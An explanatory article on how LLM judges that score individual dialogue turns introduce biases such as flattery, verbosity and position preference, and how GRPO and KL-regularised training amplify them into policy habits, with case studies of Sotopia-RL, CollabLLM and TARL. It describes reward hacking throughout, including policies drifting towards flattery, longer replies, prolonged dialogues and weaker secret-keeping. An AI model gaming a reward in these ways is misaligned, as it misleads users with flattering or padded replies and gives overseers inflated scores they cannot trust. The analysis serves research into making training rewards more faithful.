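# Biases of LLM judges that reward single turns in dialogue training

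## What a judge model is and what counts as its bias

Dialogue models are language models that hold conversations with people. Developers train them in part by reinforcement learning: the model writes a reply, the reply gets a score, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. For some years the scores came directly or indirectly from people. Increasingly they come from a second language model, called a judge or LLM-as-a-judge (LLM is short for large language model), which may score each of the dialogue model's messages separately. Judges are fast and cheap, but they can give higher scores for features that people reading the same reply would not reward, and a model trained on those scores can learn to produce those features regularly.

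Suppose a user writes that her bread dough has barely risen after three hours in a cold kitchen, and asks whether to throw it out. One reply tells her to keep it, since dough rises slowly in the cold, and to move it somewhere warmer until it has doubled in size. Another praises her question, says she has a baker's instincts, gives the same advice under three bold headings and then summarizes it. A person who reads both prefers the plain reply. A judge model asked to score replies out of ten gives the plain one 7 and the flattering one 8.

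### From a score to a change in the model

The model in training is the *policy*, and the number it gets for a reply is the *reward*. In the basic loop that Lambert (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the policy generates replies to a batch of prompts, a reward model scores them, and an optimiser slightly shifts the policy's probabilities. The direction and size of that shift depend on the *advantage*, which is how much better or worse than expected a reply scored. A reply becomes more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

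"Expected" needs a baseline, and a popular way of getting one is *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a method from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The policy writes several replies to the same prompt, and the average score of the group serves as the baseline. For reply *i* in a group of *G* replies with rewards *r*, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

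If the policy writes four replies about the dough, two plain ones that score 7 and two flattering ones that score 8, the mean score is 7.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5. The plain replies get an advantage of −1 and the flattering ones +1, so the update pushes the policy towards flattery. Adding two points to all four scores would leave these advantages unchanged. A judge that is equally generous to every reply therefore does no harm under GRPO, because only score differences between replies to the same prompt affect the advantages.

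Conversations add a difficulty because the quality of a *turn*, or utterance (one message by one speaker), depends partly on what comes after it. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of multi-turn interaction, describes this formally. Each reply changes the state of the conversation, and the next user message depends on that state. Training therefore needs a source for the next user message, often a *user simulator*, which is a language model that plays the human side.

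Suppose the conversation about the dough has six replies and earns a single high score because the loaf turns out well. One reply solves the problem by asking how warm the kitchen is. Another gives a wrong oven temperature, which the user ignores. Plain GRPO gives every word of all six replies the same advantage, so training reinforces the wrong temperature as much as the useful question. The problem worsens as conversations get longer. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on the subject, Zhang (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that makes one mistake at its third turn, so dozens of correct later actions receive the same penalty as the mistake.

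*Turn-level credit assignment* means working out how much each turn contributed to the result and rewarding it accordingly. One way to do this is to have a judge score each turn, either as soon as the policy has written it or after the conversation has ended. A score given afterward, with the whole transcript in view, is called a *hindsight label*. Even a hindsight label is the judge's opinion of a turn's contribution, not a measurement of it. Zhang proves that when something relevant stays hidden, two situations can produce identical transcripts and results even though the turn helped in one and did harm in the other. Telling them apart requires going back to the same point and trying a different reply to see what happens, so without such a check, a judge's turn score is a proxy for credit.

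### Kinds of judge

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes *scalar reward models*, which return only a number, from *generative reward models*, which write a critique from which a program extracts the score. A semi-scalar model produces both a critique and a separate number. A generative reward model is thus a judge whose written verdict serves as a training reward. A scalar model nearly always returns the same number for the same reply, whereas a generative model can reason differently on each run and reach a different score. This variation adds noise, but it also lets developers average over several runs.

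Judges can also be *pointwise*, giving each reply its own score, or *pairwise*, picking the better of two. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) notes that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates, but that single scores may miss small differences and are less stable if the judge changes. GRPO depends on those small differences. In *RRC* (2026), a pointwise generative reward model gave near-certain verdicts, so replies of similar quality got almost the same reward.

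The other distinction is where the preferences come from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare replies, and developers usually fit a scalar reward model to their choices, so even here a model usually scores the policy's replies. In *reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF), a language model supplies the preferences or the rewards. The term comes from a paper on "constitutional AI" by the AI company Anthropic. RLAIF has spread largely because it is cheaper. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human comparison costs a dollar or more and an AI comparison less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias" and AI data "low-noise and high-bias". This is a useful first approximation, though he notes in the same book that human raters also pass on to models a preference for flattery, wordiness and formatting.

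### Bias against a stated human standard

A taste for long replies is not in itself a defect in a judge. People often like a longer answer too, and sometimes they are right. *Judge bias* here means a systematic effect of some feature on the judge's score that differs from the effect of that feature on a chosen human standard. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, write nearly the same idea as an equation:

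$$Z^{\text{judge}} = \beta\, Z^{\text{human}} + \gamma^{\top} X$$

*Z*<sup>human</sup> is the underlying human score for a reply, β is a scaling factor, and *X* is a list of features such as length or cheerfulness. *Z*<sup>human</sup> already includes people's preferences about length, so the coefficients γ measure only what the judge adds or subtracts beyond that. A γ of zero for length means the judge has no length bias, even if both the judge and people strongly prefer long answers. Maia Polo and colleagues point out that removing a preference that a judge shares with people can therefore move its scores further from theirs.

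Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, apply the same logic in an experiment on answers to standalone questions. They rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time and counted how often judges and people chose the exaggerated version. By their standard, a good judge chooses it as often as people do, even if that isn't half the time.

Researchers who measure a judge's bias have to state which human standard they are using. The verdicts could come from experts, paid raters or the users themselves, and the standard could be one person's verdict or the majority of three. A judge can match paid raters who skim and still be biased relative to experts who check the facts.

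The judge's score of 8 for the flattering reply about the dough could have at least four causes, which people often confuse. Three checks are enough to tell them apart.

| Cause of the higher score | Judge the pair many times | Ask people which reply they prefer | Ask people to apply the judge's written criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | No lasting winner | Plain reply | Plain reply |
| Bias shared with people | Flattering reply wins | Flattering reply | Flattering reply |
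| Bias of the judge alone | Flattering reply wins | Plain reply | Plain reply |
| Badly chosen criteria | Flattering reply wins | Plain reply | Flattering reply |

**Noise** has no consistent direction, so it slows training without pulling the policy towards any particular style, and averaging repeated verdicts reduces it. A preference for whichever reply comes first in the prompt is systematic, but if the order is random, it favours every style equally often and acts as noise in training.

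**Shared bias** is the hardest to notice because comparing a judge with human raters doesn't reveal it. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reviews research in which made-up references and rich formatting swayed both people and LLM judges. Under the definition above, this counts as judge bias if the standard is a reader who looks up the references, but not if the standard is ordinary raters. In many cases, the bias is only partly shared. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which tested multi-turn spoken dialogue, measured a length bias of 12.9% in people and 17.3% in LLM judges, so most of the judges' bias is shared with people and only the excess is specific to the judges.

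Most of the worry about training concerns **judge-only bias**, because it teaches the policy something that people never asked for. Flattery looks like an example. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, LLM judges chose the more sycophantic answer about 75 to 85% of the time, and people chose it about half the time. The human figure rests on only 100 pairs, but the gap is well beyond what chance would produce. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports a more extreme case. A panel of LLM judges preferred short stories by "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, in 98.3% of pairs, compared with 55.2% for human readers. Averaging across the judges did not remove the bias, because all five judge set-ups leaned the same way. The method had agreed well with people on an earlier set of stories, so agreement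 on older text does not guarantee agreement on newer text.

**Rubric error** is a fault in the *rubric*, the written criteria that a judge is told to score against. The widely copied judge prompt from Zheng and colleagues tells the judge to consider the "level of detail" of a response, among other things, and a few lines later tells it not to let length influence the verdict. A judge that gives the longer answer about the dough an extra point for detail is arguably following its instructions. If the developer wanted short answers, the remedy is to rewrite the rubric. A better judge will not fix the problem and may make it worse, because it will apply the wrong criterion more consistently.

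Shared bias, judge-only bias and rubric error all make *reward hacking* possible. In reward hacking, the policy raises its reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure, and may even make it worse.

### The 2023 study that named the biases

Much of this vocabulary comes from a June 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues. They built MT-Bench, a set of 80 tasks that each include a follow-up request after the first answer, and had GPT-4, other models and 58 people, mostly graduate students, judge the answers. With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with the human raters on first-turn answers 85% of the time, and the raters agreed with each other 81% of the time. This result did a lot to get LLM judges accepted. When ties are included, and verdicts that flipped when the answers swapped places are counted as ties, the figures drop to 66% and 63%.

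The same paper named three biases. *Position bias* is a preference for an answer because of its place in the prompt. The researchers generated pairs of very similar answers and swapped their order. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65% of cases, and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, in 24%. *Verbosity bias* is a preference for longer answers that are no better. The researchers took 23 answers containing a list and added a reworded copy of the list before the original. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the longer version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 9%. *Self-enhancement bias* is a tendency to favour one's own answers. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people gave it, and Claude-v1 25% higher, but GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the researchers left open whether models have this bias. Later papers mostly call it *self-preference* and often extend the term to text by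 other models in the judge's family.

Two less famous findings matter more for dialogue. First, when the researchers split a two-turn exchange across two prompts, GPT-4 could lose track of what the assistant had said earlier and judge the second answer against the wrong text. They illustrate this with a single case and give no failure rate, but showing the judge both complete conversations in one prompt greatly reduced the problem. A judge that scores single turns evidently needs to see the earlier ones too. Second, GPT-4's agreement with people depended on how closely matched the two competing models were, rising from 70% for similar models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. GRPO compares replies from a single policy, which are likely to be even more closely matched, so the headline figure probably overstates how often judges would agree with people when used in GRPO.

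In MT-Bench, unlike in a real conversation, the follow-up request is the same whatever the model answered. Li and colleagues therefore class it as static evaluation, separate from interactive tasks, where a reply changes what the user says next.

Later work added more biases to the list. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) counts eleven, including a preference for positive, agreeable wording and for appeals to authority. Stronger judges have done better but are still not neutral. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the recent model MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order of the two answers was swapped.

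### What different kinds of evidence can answer

Most studies take only one approach to the question of whether a judge's biases harm the dialogue model trained on its scores. Theoretical work analyzes how far a policy will drift if its reward contains a given error. The results hold under the stated assumptions, but real judges may not make that error. Controlled tests change one feature of a reply and check whether the judge's score moves. They are good at isolating causes, but they don't show whether people would have reacted the same way. To find that out, researchers have people and judges rate the same text. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) warns that a single agreement figure can hide the quirks of an individual judge, so such a figure is weak evidence and the comparison has to be made feature by feature.

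Only training runs can show whether a policy learns a judge's bias, but they are also the easiest evidence to misread, because a model's replies may grow longer during training for reasons unrelated to the judge. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by using a judge whose error they know in advance or planted themselves. Trials of remedies test whether the policy's habit fades after someone corrects the judge. If nothing else changed between the two runs, these trials are also some of the best evidence that the judge caused the habit.

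## How a judge's scores become rewards for single turns

To score a turn, a judge can look at the conversation up to that point, the finished transcript, or a simulated continuation. In the bread dough example, the reply asks how warm the kitchen is. A judge that sees only the conversation so far may mark the reply down because the user wanted an answer and got a question. A judge that sees the whole transcript can tell that the question led to the right advice. With a simulated continuation, another model plays the user for a few more turns and the judge scores the result. The judge's own preferences can affect the score in all three cases, but at different steps.

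### Sotopia-RL, step by step

In *SOTOPIA-RL*, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to pursue goals in conversation. They used SOTOPIA, a simulated environment in which two language models play characters with private goals, such as persuading a friend to share the only blanket on a cold camping trip. When the conversation ends, OpenAI's GPT-4o reads it and gives each character a goal score *G* from 0 to 10. It also scores six other dimensions, including believability, the state of the relationship and whether the character gave away a secret.

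The pipeline starts with GPT-4o playing both characters in 100 scenarios. The policy, an open model with 7 billion parameters called Qwen2.5-7B, first learns to imitate these dialogues, a step known as *behaviour cloning*. It therefore picks up GPT-4o's writing style before it receives any reward.

GPT-4o then rereads each finished episode and rates how much every utterance by one character contributed to the result, from 0 for no effect to 3 for a significant one. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, this rating is the attribution score *A*, and the reward for utterance *a<sub>t</sub>* in episode τ is

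$$r_t = G \cdot A(a_t, \tau)$$

A decisive utterance earns the score of its whole conversation, whether that score is 9 or 3. The prompt tells GPT-4o to rate how critical the utterance was and to ignore its quality, which should keep a preference for polished prose from affecting the label. But the instructions for the goal dimension also define an effective utterance as one that draws a positive response from the other character, which GPT-4o also plays. Whatever GPT-4o responds to warmly can therefore raise the label, even if the judge follows its instructions perfectly.

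GPT-4o repeats the rating for other dimensions, and Yu and colleagues rescale the scores *r* on each dimension to the range from 0 to 1:

$$r_{\text{rescaled}} = \frac{r - r_{\text{lowest}}}{r_{\text{highest}} - r_{\text{lowest}}}$$

The final label is the unweighted average of three dimensions: goal, relationship and knowledge gained. The paper does not specify whether the lowest and highest scores come from one episode or from the whole data set. If they come from one episode, *G* cancels out of the fraction, and the best line of a failed conversation gets the same reward as the best line of a successful one. Rescaling can also magnify small differences between scores.

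These labels exist only for finished conversations, so they can't score the policy's new utterances. Yu and colleagues therefore train a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B to predict an utterance's label from the utterance and the history before it. This scalar reward model's input doesn't include the other character's response, so it has to predict from the wording whether a line will work. If long, warm lines tended to get high labels in GPT-4o's dialogues, length and warmth help predict the label, and the model will reward them even where they achieve nothing.

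In the last step, the policy receives a conversation history and writes 16 candidates for the next utterance. The reward model scores them, and GRPO reinforces the better ones. No character replies to any of the candidates, so training works on single turns. The policy gets the benefit of hindsight only through what the reward model learned from other conversations.

### How to divide the credit

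Yu and colleagues compared four rules for turning an episode's score into utterance rewards, using the goal dimension alone. Suppose an episode scored 8 and the character spoke four times, with importance ratings of 0, 1, 3 and 2. The last column gives the average goal score that GPT-4o gave the trained models on SOTOPIA-hard, a set of 14 difficult scenarios. A model trained with behaviour cloning alone scored 6.76.

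| Rule | Rewards for the four utterances | Goal score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform: every utterance gets *G* | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 5.61 |
| Singular: the most critical one gets *G* | 0, 0, 8, 0 | 6.64 |
| Scaled: shares of *G* that add up to *G* | 0, 1.3, 4, 2.7 | 6.74 |
| Direct: each utterance rated independently | 0, 2.7, 8, 5.3 | 7.21 |

Only the direct rule improved on the model that training started from. Uniform rewards treat a goodbye the same as the proposal that settled the matter. The scaled rule has a less obvious fault. It gives a good utterance a smaller reward just because the conversation contained other good ones. Yu and colleagues attribute the direct rule's success to the freedom it gives the judge, but that freedom also means the rule constrains the judge's preferences least.

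*SAVOIR* (2026) instead divides credit with the Shapley value, a formula from cooperative game theory. An utterance's share is the average amount it adds to the expected future utility, taken over all orders in which the utterances could join the set. Utterances with identical contributions get identical shares, and the shares add up to the total. The formula removes discretion from the division but not from the total, so if a judge supplies the total, the judge's bias passes into the shares.

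Yu and colleagues also varied what the rewards measured. Training on the relationship dimension alone gave a goal score of 7.24, about as good as the 7.21 from training on the goal itself. Perhaps getting on well with people helps characters get what they want, or perhaps GPT-4o scores friendly characters as more successful. We can't separate these explanations using the scores. The advantage of combining dimensions depends a good deal on the mixture. Combining goal, relationship and knowledge raised the score to 7.81, but doubling the weight of any one of them lowered it to between 7.05 and 7.41, and adding believability as a fourth dimension lowered it to 6.30.

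### Hindsight against the past alone

In the clearest ablation, Yu and colleagues had the LLM label utterances using only the earlier turns, then trained the reward model and policy under the same settings as before. The goal score was 6.69, slightly below behaviour cloning, compared with 7.81 with hindsight labels. Both reward models scored the policy's new utterances from the earlier turns alone, so the difference must come from the labels. However, GPT-4o gave all three scores, and people did not rate the model trained on past-only labels.

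A judge that sees only the conversation so far can still be useful if something else supplies the outcome. *SocialRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that reads the scenario, the history and the new utterance, then writes two to four yes-or-no criteria for each of six dimensions, such as goal advancement and persona consistency. The utterance's score on each dimension is the share of criteria it passes. The same judge decides whether the conversation is in its early, middle or late stage and proposes weights for the dimensions, within limits set by the program. Its preferences can therefore influence the criteria, the scoring and the weights.

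Wang and colleagues multiply these turn scores by 0.3 and add a reward for the final outcome at the last turn. They train with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which uses a second network to estimate the remaining reward, so that an early turn gets credit for what follows it. Their version of Qwen2.5-7B reached 52.3% goal achievement, compared with 47.4% for behaviour cloning. Because the formula never gives a turn a score below zero, each extra turn adds reward or at worst nothing, which gives the policy some incentive to prolong the dialogue.

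Scoring a reply without its context is risky. *Echo-N1* (2025) describes a reward model for human-sounding replies that worked this way. It did reasonably well when tested in isolation, but during reinforcement learning it led to severe reward hacking, in which the policy produced sentences that sounded natural on the surface but lacked logical consistency.

Hindsight can also introduce bias, because a judge that is shown the outcome may let it influence all its scores. *SocialGym* (2026) offers a hint of this from 4,588 episodes of multi-player games with known winners. A judge read each full transcript, including the result, and scored the players on SOTOPIA's seven dimensions. Its overall scores ranked the higher-earning player above the other in 92.5% of pairs, and in 81.0% with the goal dimension left out, although most of the remaining dimensions are supposed to measure qualities like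 believability and knowledge. Winners may really be more believable, but the same pattern would appear if the result influenced the judge's scores on the other dimensions. In training, a judge with that bias would reward whatever the winning side happened to say.

### Agreement among models and agreement with people

Yu and colleagues asked several other language models to label the same utterances, to show that the labels don't depend on GPT-4o. Labels from different models correlated at above 0.7. This is good evidence that a weaker and cheaper model could do the labelling, but poor evidence that the labels match human judgement, because models trained on similar text can share a preference that people lack.

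Models that share a bias can agree with each other more than with the human judgement. Suppose each model's label is the sum of three independent parts: the human judgement (variance 1), a bias common to all the models (variance 1) and noise specific to that model (variance 0.5). The labels of two such models correlate at 2/2.5 = 0.8, but each correlates with the human judgement at only 1/√2.5, or about 0.63.

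Yu and colleagues checked GPT-4o's labels against people's in an appendix. Four annotators labelled every utterance in 20 episodes. Their labels had correlations of 0.64 to 0.77 with GPT-4o's and 0.72 to 0.93 with each other's. GPT-4o's labels therefore track people's fairly well, though less closely than people's labels track each other. The researchers had already refined the prompt using an earlier set of human annotations, which probably helped.

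However, this check only measures whether GPT-4o and people agree on which moments of a finished conversation mattered. Some of those judgments are easy, since greetings rarely affect the outcome. Training with GRPO relies on a comparison the check doesn't cover, between 16 possible replies at the same point in a conversation. A judge could reliably tell proposals from greetings and still prefer the wordier of two equally good proposals.

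Yu and colleagues argue that the intermediate labels need not match human ones at all, as long as both people and LLMs find that the trained policy has improved. This position is reasonable, but it depends entirely on the human evaluation of the policy.

### Testing the claim of no reward hacking

The paper flatly rejects reward hacking as an explanation for its gains, partly because the gains held when the judge changed. Five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, scored Sotopia-RL above both behaviour cloning and the version trained on the goal reward alone (GOAL-RL). Sotopia-RL also did best with each of five conversation partners, though its lead over behaviour cloning shrank from 0.99 points with a cloned partner to 0.17 with Claude. These checks make it unlikely that the policy merely learned quirks specific to GPT-4o or how to exploit one partner. However, changing the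 judge would not reveal a preference that LLM judges share.

The human evaluation is the better test. Annotators scored goal completion in 28 conversations per model, using the same scale as GPT-4o. Two annotators scored each conversation without knowing which model it came from.

| Model | GPT-4o's score | Human score | Words per utterance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sotopia-π (an earlier method without turn rewards) | 6.84 | 5.41 | 35.5 |
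| GOAL-RL | 7.21 | 5.80 | 51.8 |
| Sotopia-RL | 7.81 | 5.89 | 76.5 |

From Sotopia-π to GOAL-RL, GPT-4o's score rose by 0.37 points and the human score by 0.39. From GOAL-RL to Sotopia-RL, which combines dimensions, GPT-4o's score rose by 0.60 but the human score by only 0.09. Over both steps, the human score rose by 0.48, about half of the 0.97 rise in GPT-4o's score.

Yu and colleagues point instead to the correlation between GPT-4o's scores and human scores, which is 0.87 for Sotopia-RL, the highest of the three models. But adding the same amount to the score of every conversation by one model doesn't change that model's correlation, and a policy that learned a habit the judge likes would raise its scores in this way. GPT-4o's average score was 1.4 points above the human average for the first two models and 1.9 points above it for Sotopia-RL.

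The reward model may be biased towards length. Sotopia-RL's utterances are twice as long as those of the behaviour-cloned model, which average 37 words, and its conversations last about 20 turns instead of 14. Yu and colleagues interpret this as a sign of richer interaction. They may be right, but a length bias would produce the same result, and they ran no comparison at equal length. A decline in secret-keeping, which the reward did not cover, is harder to interpret as richness. Over the full set of 90 scenarios, the average secret-keeping score, where 0 is perfect and −10 the worst, fell from −0.09 after behaviour cloning to −0.61.

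None of this proves reward hacking, because the human averages are imprecise with 28 conversations per model. If human scores have a standard deviation of about two points across conversations, which is a guess, the difference between two models has a standard error of around 0.5. The human gain of 0.48 could then be luck, and so could its shortfall against GPT-4o. The policy probably did improve, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

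Later work gives more reason for caution. Wang and colleagues retrained Sotopia-RL as a baseline for SocialRL. Averaged over four opponents, it reached 48.6% goal achievement, compared with 47.4% for behaviour cloning, but its relationship score was lower. The lead in goal achievement was small, although this was a rival's baseline on different scenarios, not a replication. *One Model, All Roles*, which trains its models by self-play and also evaluates them in SOTOPIA, lists reward hacking among its practical problems.

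### Simulating the rest of the conversation

A finished transcript contains just one continuation of each turn. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, generate several. To score a reply, they let the conversation run on from it for up to two more turns, with the small model GPT-4o-mini playing the user, and repeat this three times. The reward for reply *m* is the average score of the extended conversations:

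$$\text{MR}(m) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{future}}\big[R(\text{past} + m + \text{future})\big]$$

$$R = R_{\text{task}} + R_{\text{judge}} - \min(\lambda \cdot \text{tokens},\, 1)$$

*R*<sub>task</sub> measures success at the task. In document editing, for instance, it is the word overlap between the assistant's draft and the text the simulated user has in mind. *R*<sub>judge</sub> is an LLM judge's rating of qualities such as engagement, from 0 to 1. The last term is a length penalty. For document editing, λ = 0.0001, so every thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) lower the reward by 0.1 points. Padding a reply therefore lowers its reward, unless the judge rates longer replies highly enough to offset the penalty.

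Which reply scores higher can depend on whether the judge rates the reply alone or simulated continuations of the conversation. In one case, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into tokens. The first reply supplies the code at once, but assumes that the user wants everything in lower case and common words removed. The second asks about such choices before writing anything. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the first reply, which looked more complete. Scores based on simulated continuations strongly favoured the second, because the assumptions turned out to be wrong and the questions led to code that worked. In a wider comparison on document editing, rewards based on simulated continuations beat three kinds of immediate reward on task success, brevity and interactivity.

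Both the judge and the simulated user introduce preferences here. The judge's rubric gives its top mark only to an assistant that asks all the relevant questions. The simulated user can see the finished target text but is prompted to save effort by being vague at first, so the assistant almost always benefits from asking questions.

Wu and colleagues tested the trained model on isolated questions about short stories, some ambiguous and some clear. They wanted it to ask for clarification on the ambiguous ones, and it did so 53% of the time, up from 16% for the original Llama-3.1-8B. But it also asked for clarification on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%.

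In a study of 201 paid participants, who each wrote a document over at least eight exchanges, satisfaction was still 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the original, and the work took 10.4% less time. This is stronger human evidence than Sotopia-RL has, because participants had whole conversations instead of reading transcripts. The study compared the trained model only with the original Llama, with and without a prompt that encourages questions, so it shows that the training helped but not how much of the benefit came from simulating future turns.

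The credit assigned by simulating users with GPT-4o-mini is what Zhang's survey calls "model-relative." It can be assumed to hold only for those simulated users until someone compares it with what real users do next.

### A judge with the answer key

A judge has less room for its own preferences when it is given the correct answer. In *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Interactive Multimodal Tool-Use Agents*, Tan, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained an agent that handles retail requests, such as exchanging a backpack for a larger one, by talking to a simulated customer and changing records in a database. Their method, Turn-level Adjudicated Reinforcement Learning (TARL), uses GPT-4.1 as the judge. After each conversation, the judge receives the full transcript and the correct database operations. It scores each turn 1 if the turn was correct, 0 if it had a minor problem or went wrong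 because of an earlier mistake, and −1 if it contained a major error. The judge can give −1 only once per conversation.

A separate program that uses no language model checks whether the agent's changes to the database match the correct ones. A match earns 10 points. The judge can add at most 5 points for good turns and subtract 5 for the major error. A conversation that fails the database check therefore can't outscore one that passes, whatever scores the judge gives.

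| Method | What the judge has in view | What else enters the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sotopia-RL | Whole transcript for the labels; past only for the reward model trained on them | Nothing |
| SocialRL | Past only | A score for the final outcome |
| CollabLLM | Past and up to two simulated turns | Task success and a fine on length |
| TARL | Whole transcript and the correct operations | A rule-based check of the result |

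The judge improved results modestly. On the retail tasks of τ-bench, a standard test for such agents, the model trained with plain GRPO completed 51.3% of tasks, and the one trained with GRPO and TARL completed 53.9%. Tan and colleagues also mixed in mathematics problems to keep the model exploring, which raised the TARL result to 57.4%. Replies were only slightly longer with TARL, averaging 210 tokens per turn compared with 204 without it.

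Tan and colleagues found that turn scores helped only when they were added up. In the successful runs, each conversation gets one total and every token in it shares the same advantage, so the judge's turn scores serve as a finer grade for the whole conversation. Tan and colleagues also tried attaching each turn's score to the end of that turn with PPO. Training became unstable, and the training reward fell below that of PPO without a judge. They suspect that this method depends too heavily on the judge scoring every turn correctly, even when the judge has the correct answers.

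## How a small preference in the judge grows during training

Whatever a judge gets to see, its verdict reaches the policy as a number. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split that number into three parts:

$$J(x, y) = r_{\text{true}}(x, y) + B(y) + \varepsilon$$

Here *x* is the conversation so far, *y* is the reply, *r*<sub>true</sub> is the reply's real quality, *B* is what the judge's biases add or subtract, and ε is noise. In their definition, reward hacking occurs when the average of *B* rises during training while the average of *r*<sub>true</sub> stays level or falls. This excludes a policy that becomes both more helpful and more flattering, even if flattery accounts for most of the rise in its score. Wang, Hao and colleagues use the same sum to plant known biases in a judge. We can also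 use it to calculate when a small *B* should matter.

### Only differences within a group count

If every reply in a GRPO group receives the same bonus, the bonus cancels out, even if its size changes from one prompt to the next. For example, a judge could add two points to every reply whenever the user sounds upset, and the policy would learn nothing from it. This follows from the GRPO formula. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that it also holds more generally for training with a *KL penalty*, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from the model that training started from.

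A judge's bias across all prompts can therefore be a poor guide to what the policy will learn. Lamparth and colleagues applied a published length correction to five reward models and tested them on standalone instructions. Across all prompts, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But among replies to the same prompt, which are what training compares, the correction left three of the four newest models with a stronger correlation than before, now in favour of short replies.

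The bonus does not cancel out when conversations differ in length and the training program sums their turn scores. If the judge scores every turn 0.1 too high, the total for a 15-turn conversation is inflated by 0.5 more than the total for a 10-turn one. This creates the same incentive to prolong the dialogue as SocialRL's turn scores.

### Eight replies to one message

Suppose the policy writes eight equally good replies to the question about the bread dough. Four of them open with an affirmation such as "Great question!", and the judge gives those four 0.8 and the others 0.7. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the affirming replies get an advantage of +1 and the plain ones get −1. A gap of 0.01 instead of 0.1 would have given the same advantages. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) makes a similar point about groups of two, where dividing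 by the standard deviation leaves only the sign of the difference.

If the quality of the replies also varies, independently of how they open, with a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard deviation of the scores is √(0.3² + 0.05²), or about 0.304. The affirmation then contributes only ±0.05/0.304, or about ±0.16, to a reply's advantage. The table shows the same calculation for other amounts of variation. The last column assumes that quality follows a normal distribution.

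| Standard deviation of quality | Contribution of the affirmation to the advantage | Groups in which the plain replies score higher on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±1.00 | 0% |
| 0.05 | ±0.71 | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | ±0.45 | 8% |
| 0.3 | ±0.16 | 32% |

Style therefore dominates the update when the candidates are otherwise alike, but it still has an effect when they differ. In the bottom row, the affirming replies score higher in about two groups out of three, and across a hundred groups they are almost certain to lead. Differences in quality slow the drift towards affirmation but don't reverse it, as long as affirming replies are no worse than the others. Noise in the judge's scores has the same effect, because it also increases the standard deviation.

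Much of the amplification comes from dividing by the standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares three versions of the method and identifies the treatment of the standard deviation as the step that changes what training optimises. Dr. GRPO, one of the three, leaves out the division, so the affirmation would contribute ±0.05 in every row of the table. A small bonus would stay small but would still push in the same direction every time.

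It is less clear how much damage the division does in practice. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of AI agents, proves that it makes updates noisier for prompts where rewards vary little. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) trains models to recommend items and rewards each item by the share of people who named it. With groups of eight answers, an item named by one person out of 40 can earn the same advantage as an item named by all 40. One training run with this reward diverged, but a run on another model with a length control went well. The paper treats the extreme amplification as a worst case.

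There is only indirect evidence of how often the candidates for a dialogue turn are alike. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, sampled several answers to each of a set of standalone prompts and counted how many differed in meaning. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the average fell from 5.28 before GRPO to 2.08 after it. If dialogue models behave the same way, their candidates grow more alike during training, and style has more influence late in training than early. But similarity in meaning is an imperfect guide to similarity in quality, because replies can match in one and differ in the other.

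The effect of the judge's preference probably also depends on the turn. Eight ways of thanking a user for a photo of the dough will be about equally good, but eight diagnoses of why it hasn't risen may differ in quality. Researchers could measure this directly by having people rate all the candidates for a sample of turns and comparing the spread of those ratings with the size of the judge's bonus.

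### How far the habit can spread

So far the calculations cover one update. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze where training ends up if it continues until the gain in reward no longer justifies the KL penalty. The trained policy is then

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where π<sub>start</sub> is the model before training, *r* is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of this quantity.) If two kinds of reply differ only by a bonus *b*, training multiplies the odds of the favoured kind by *e*<sup>*b*/β</sup>.

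Suppose the policy opens 10% of its replies with an affirmation and the judge's bonus is 0.1. With β at 0.1, the share rises to 23%. With β at 0.02, the value Lamparth and colleagues used in their own training runs, it rises to 94%. These figures are illustrative, because the effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards. Lamparth and colleagues note that multiplying every reward by a number has the same effect as dividing β by that number. Dividing scores by a standard deviation of 0.05, as GRPO did in the first row of the table, is therefore roughly like making the penalty twenty times weaker.

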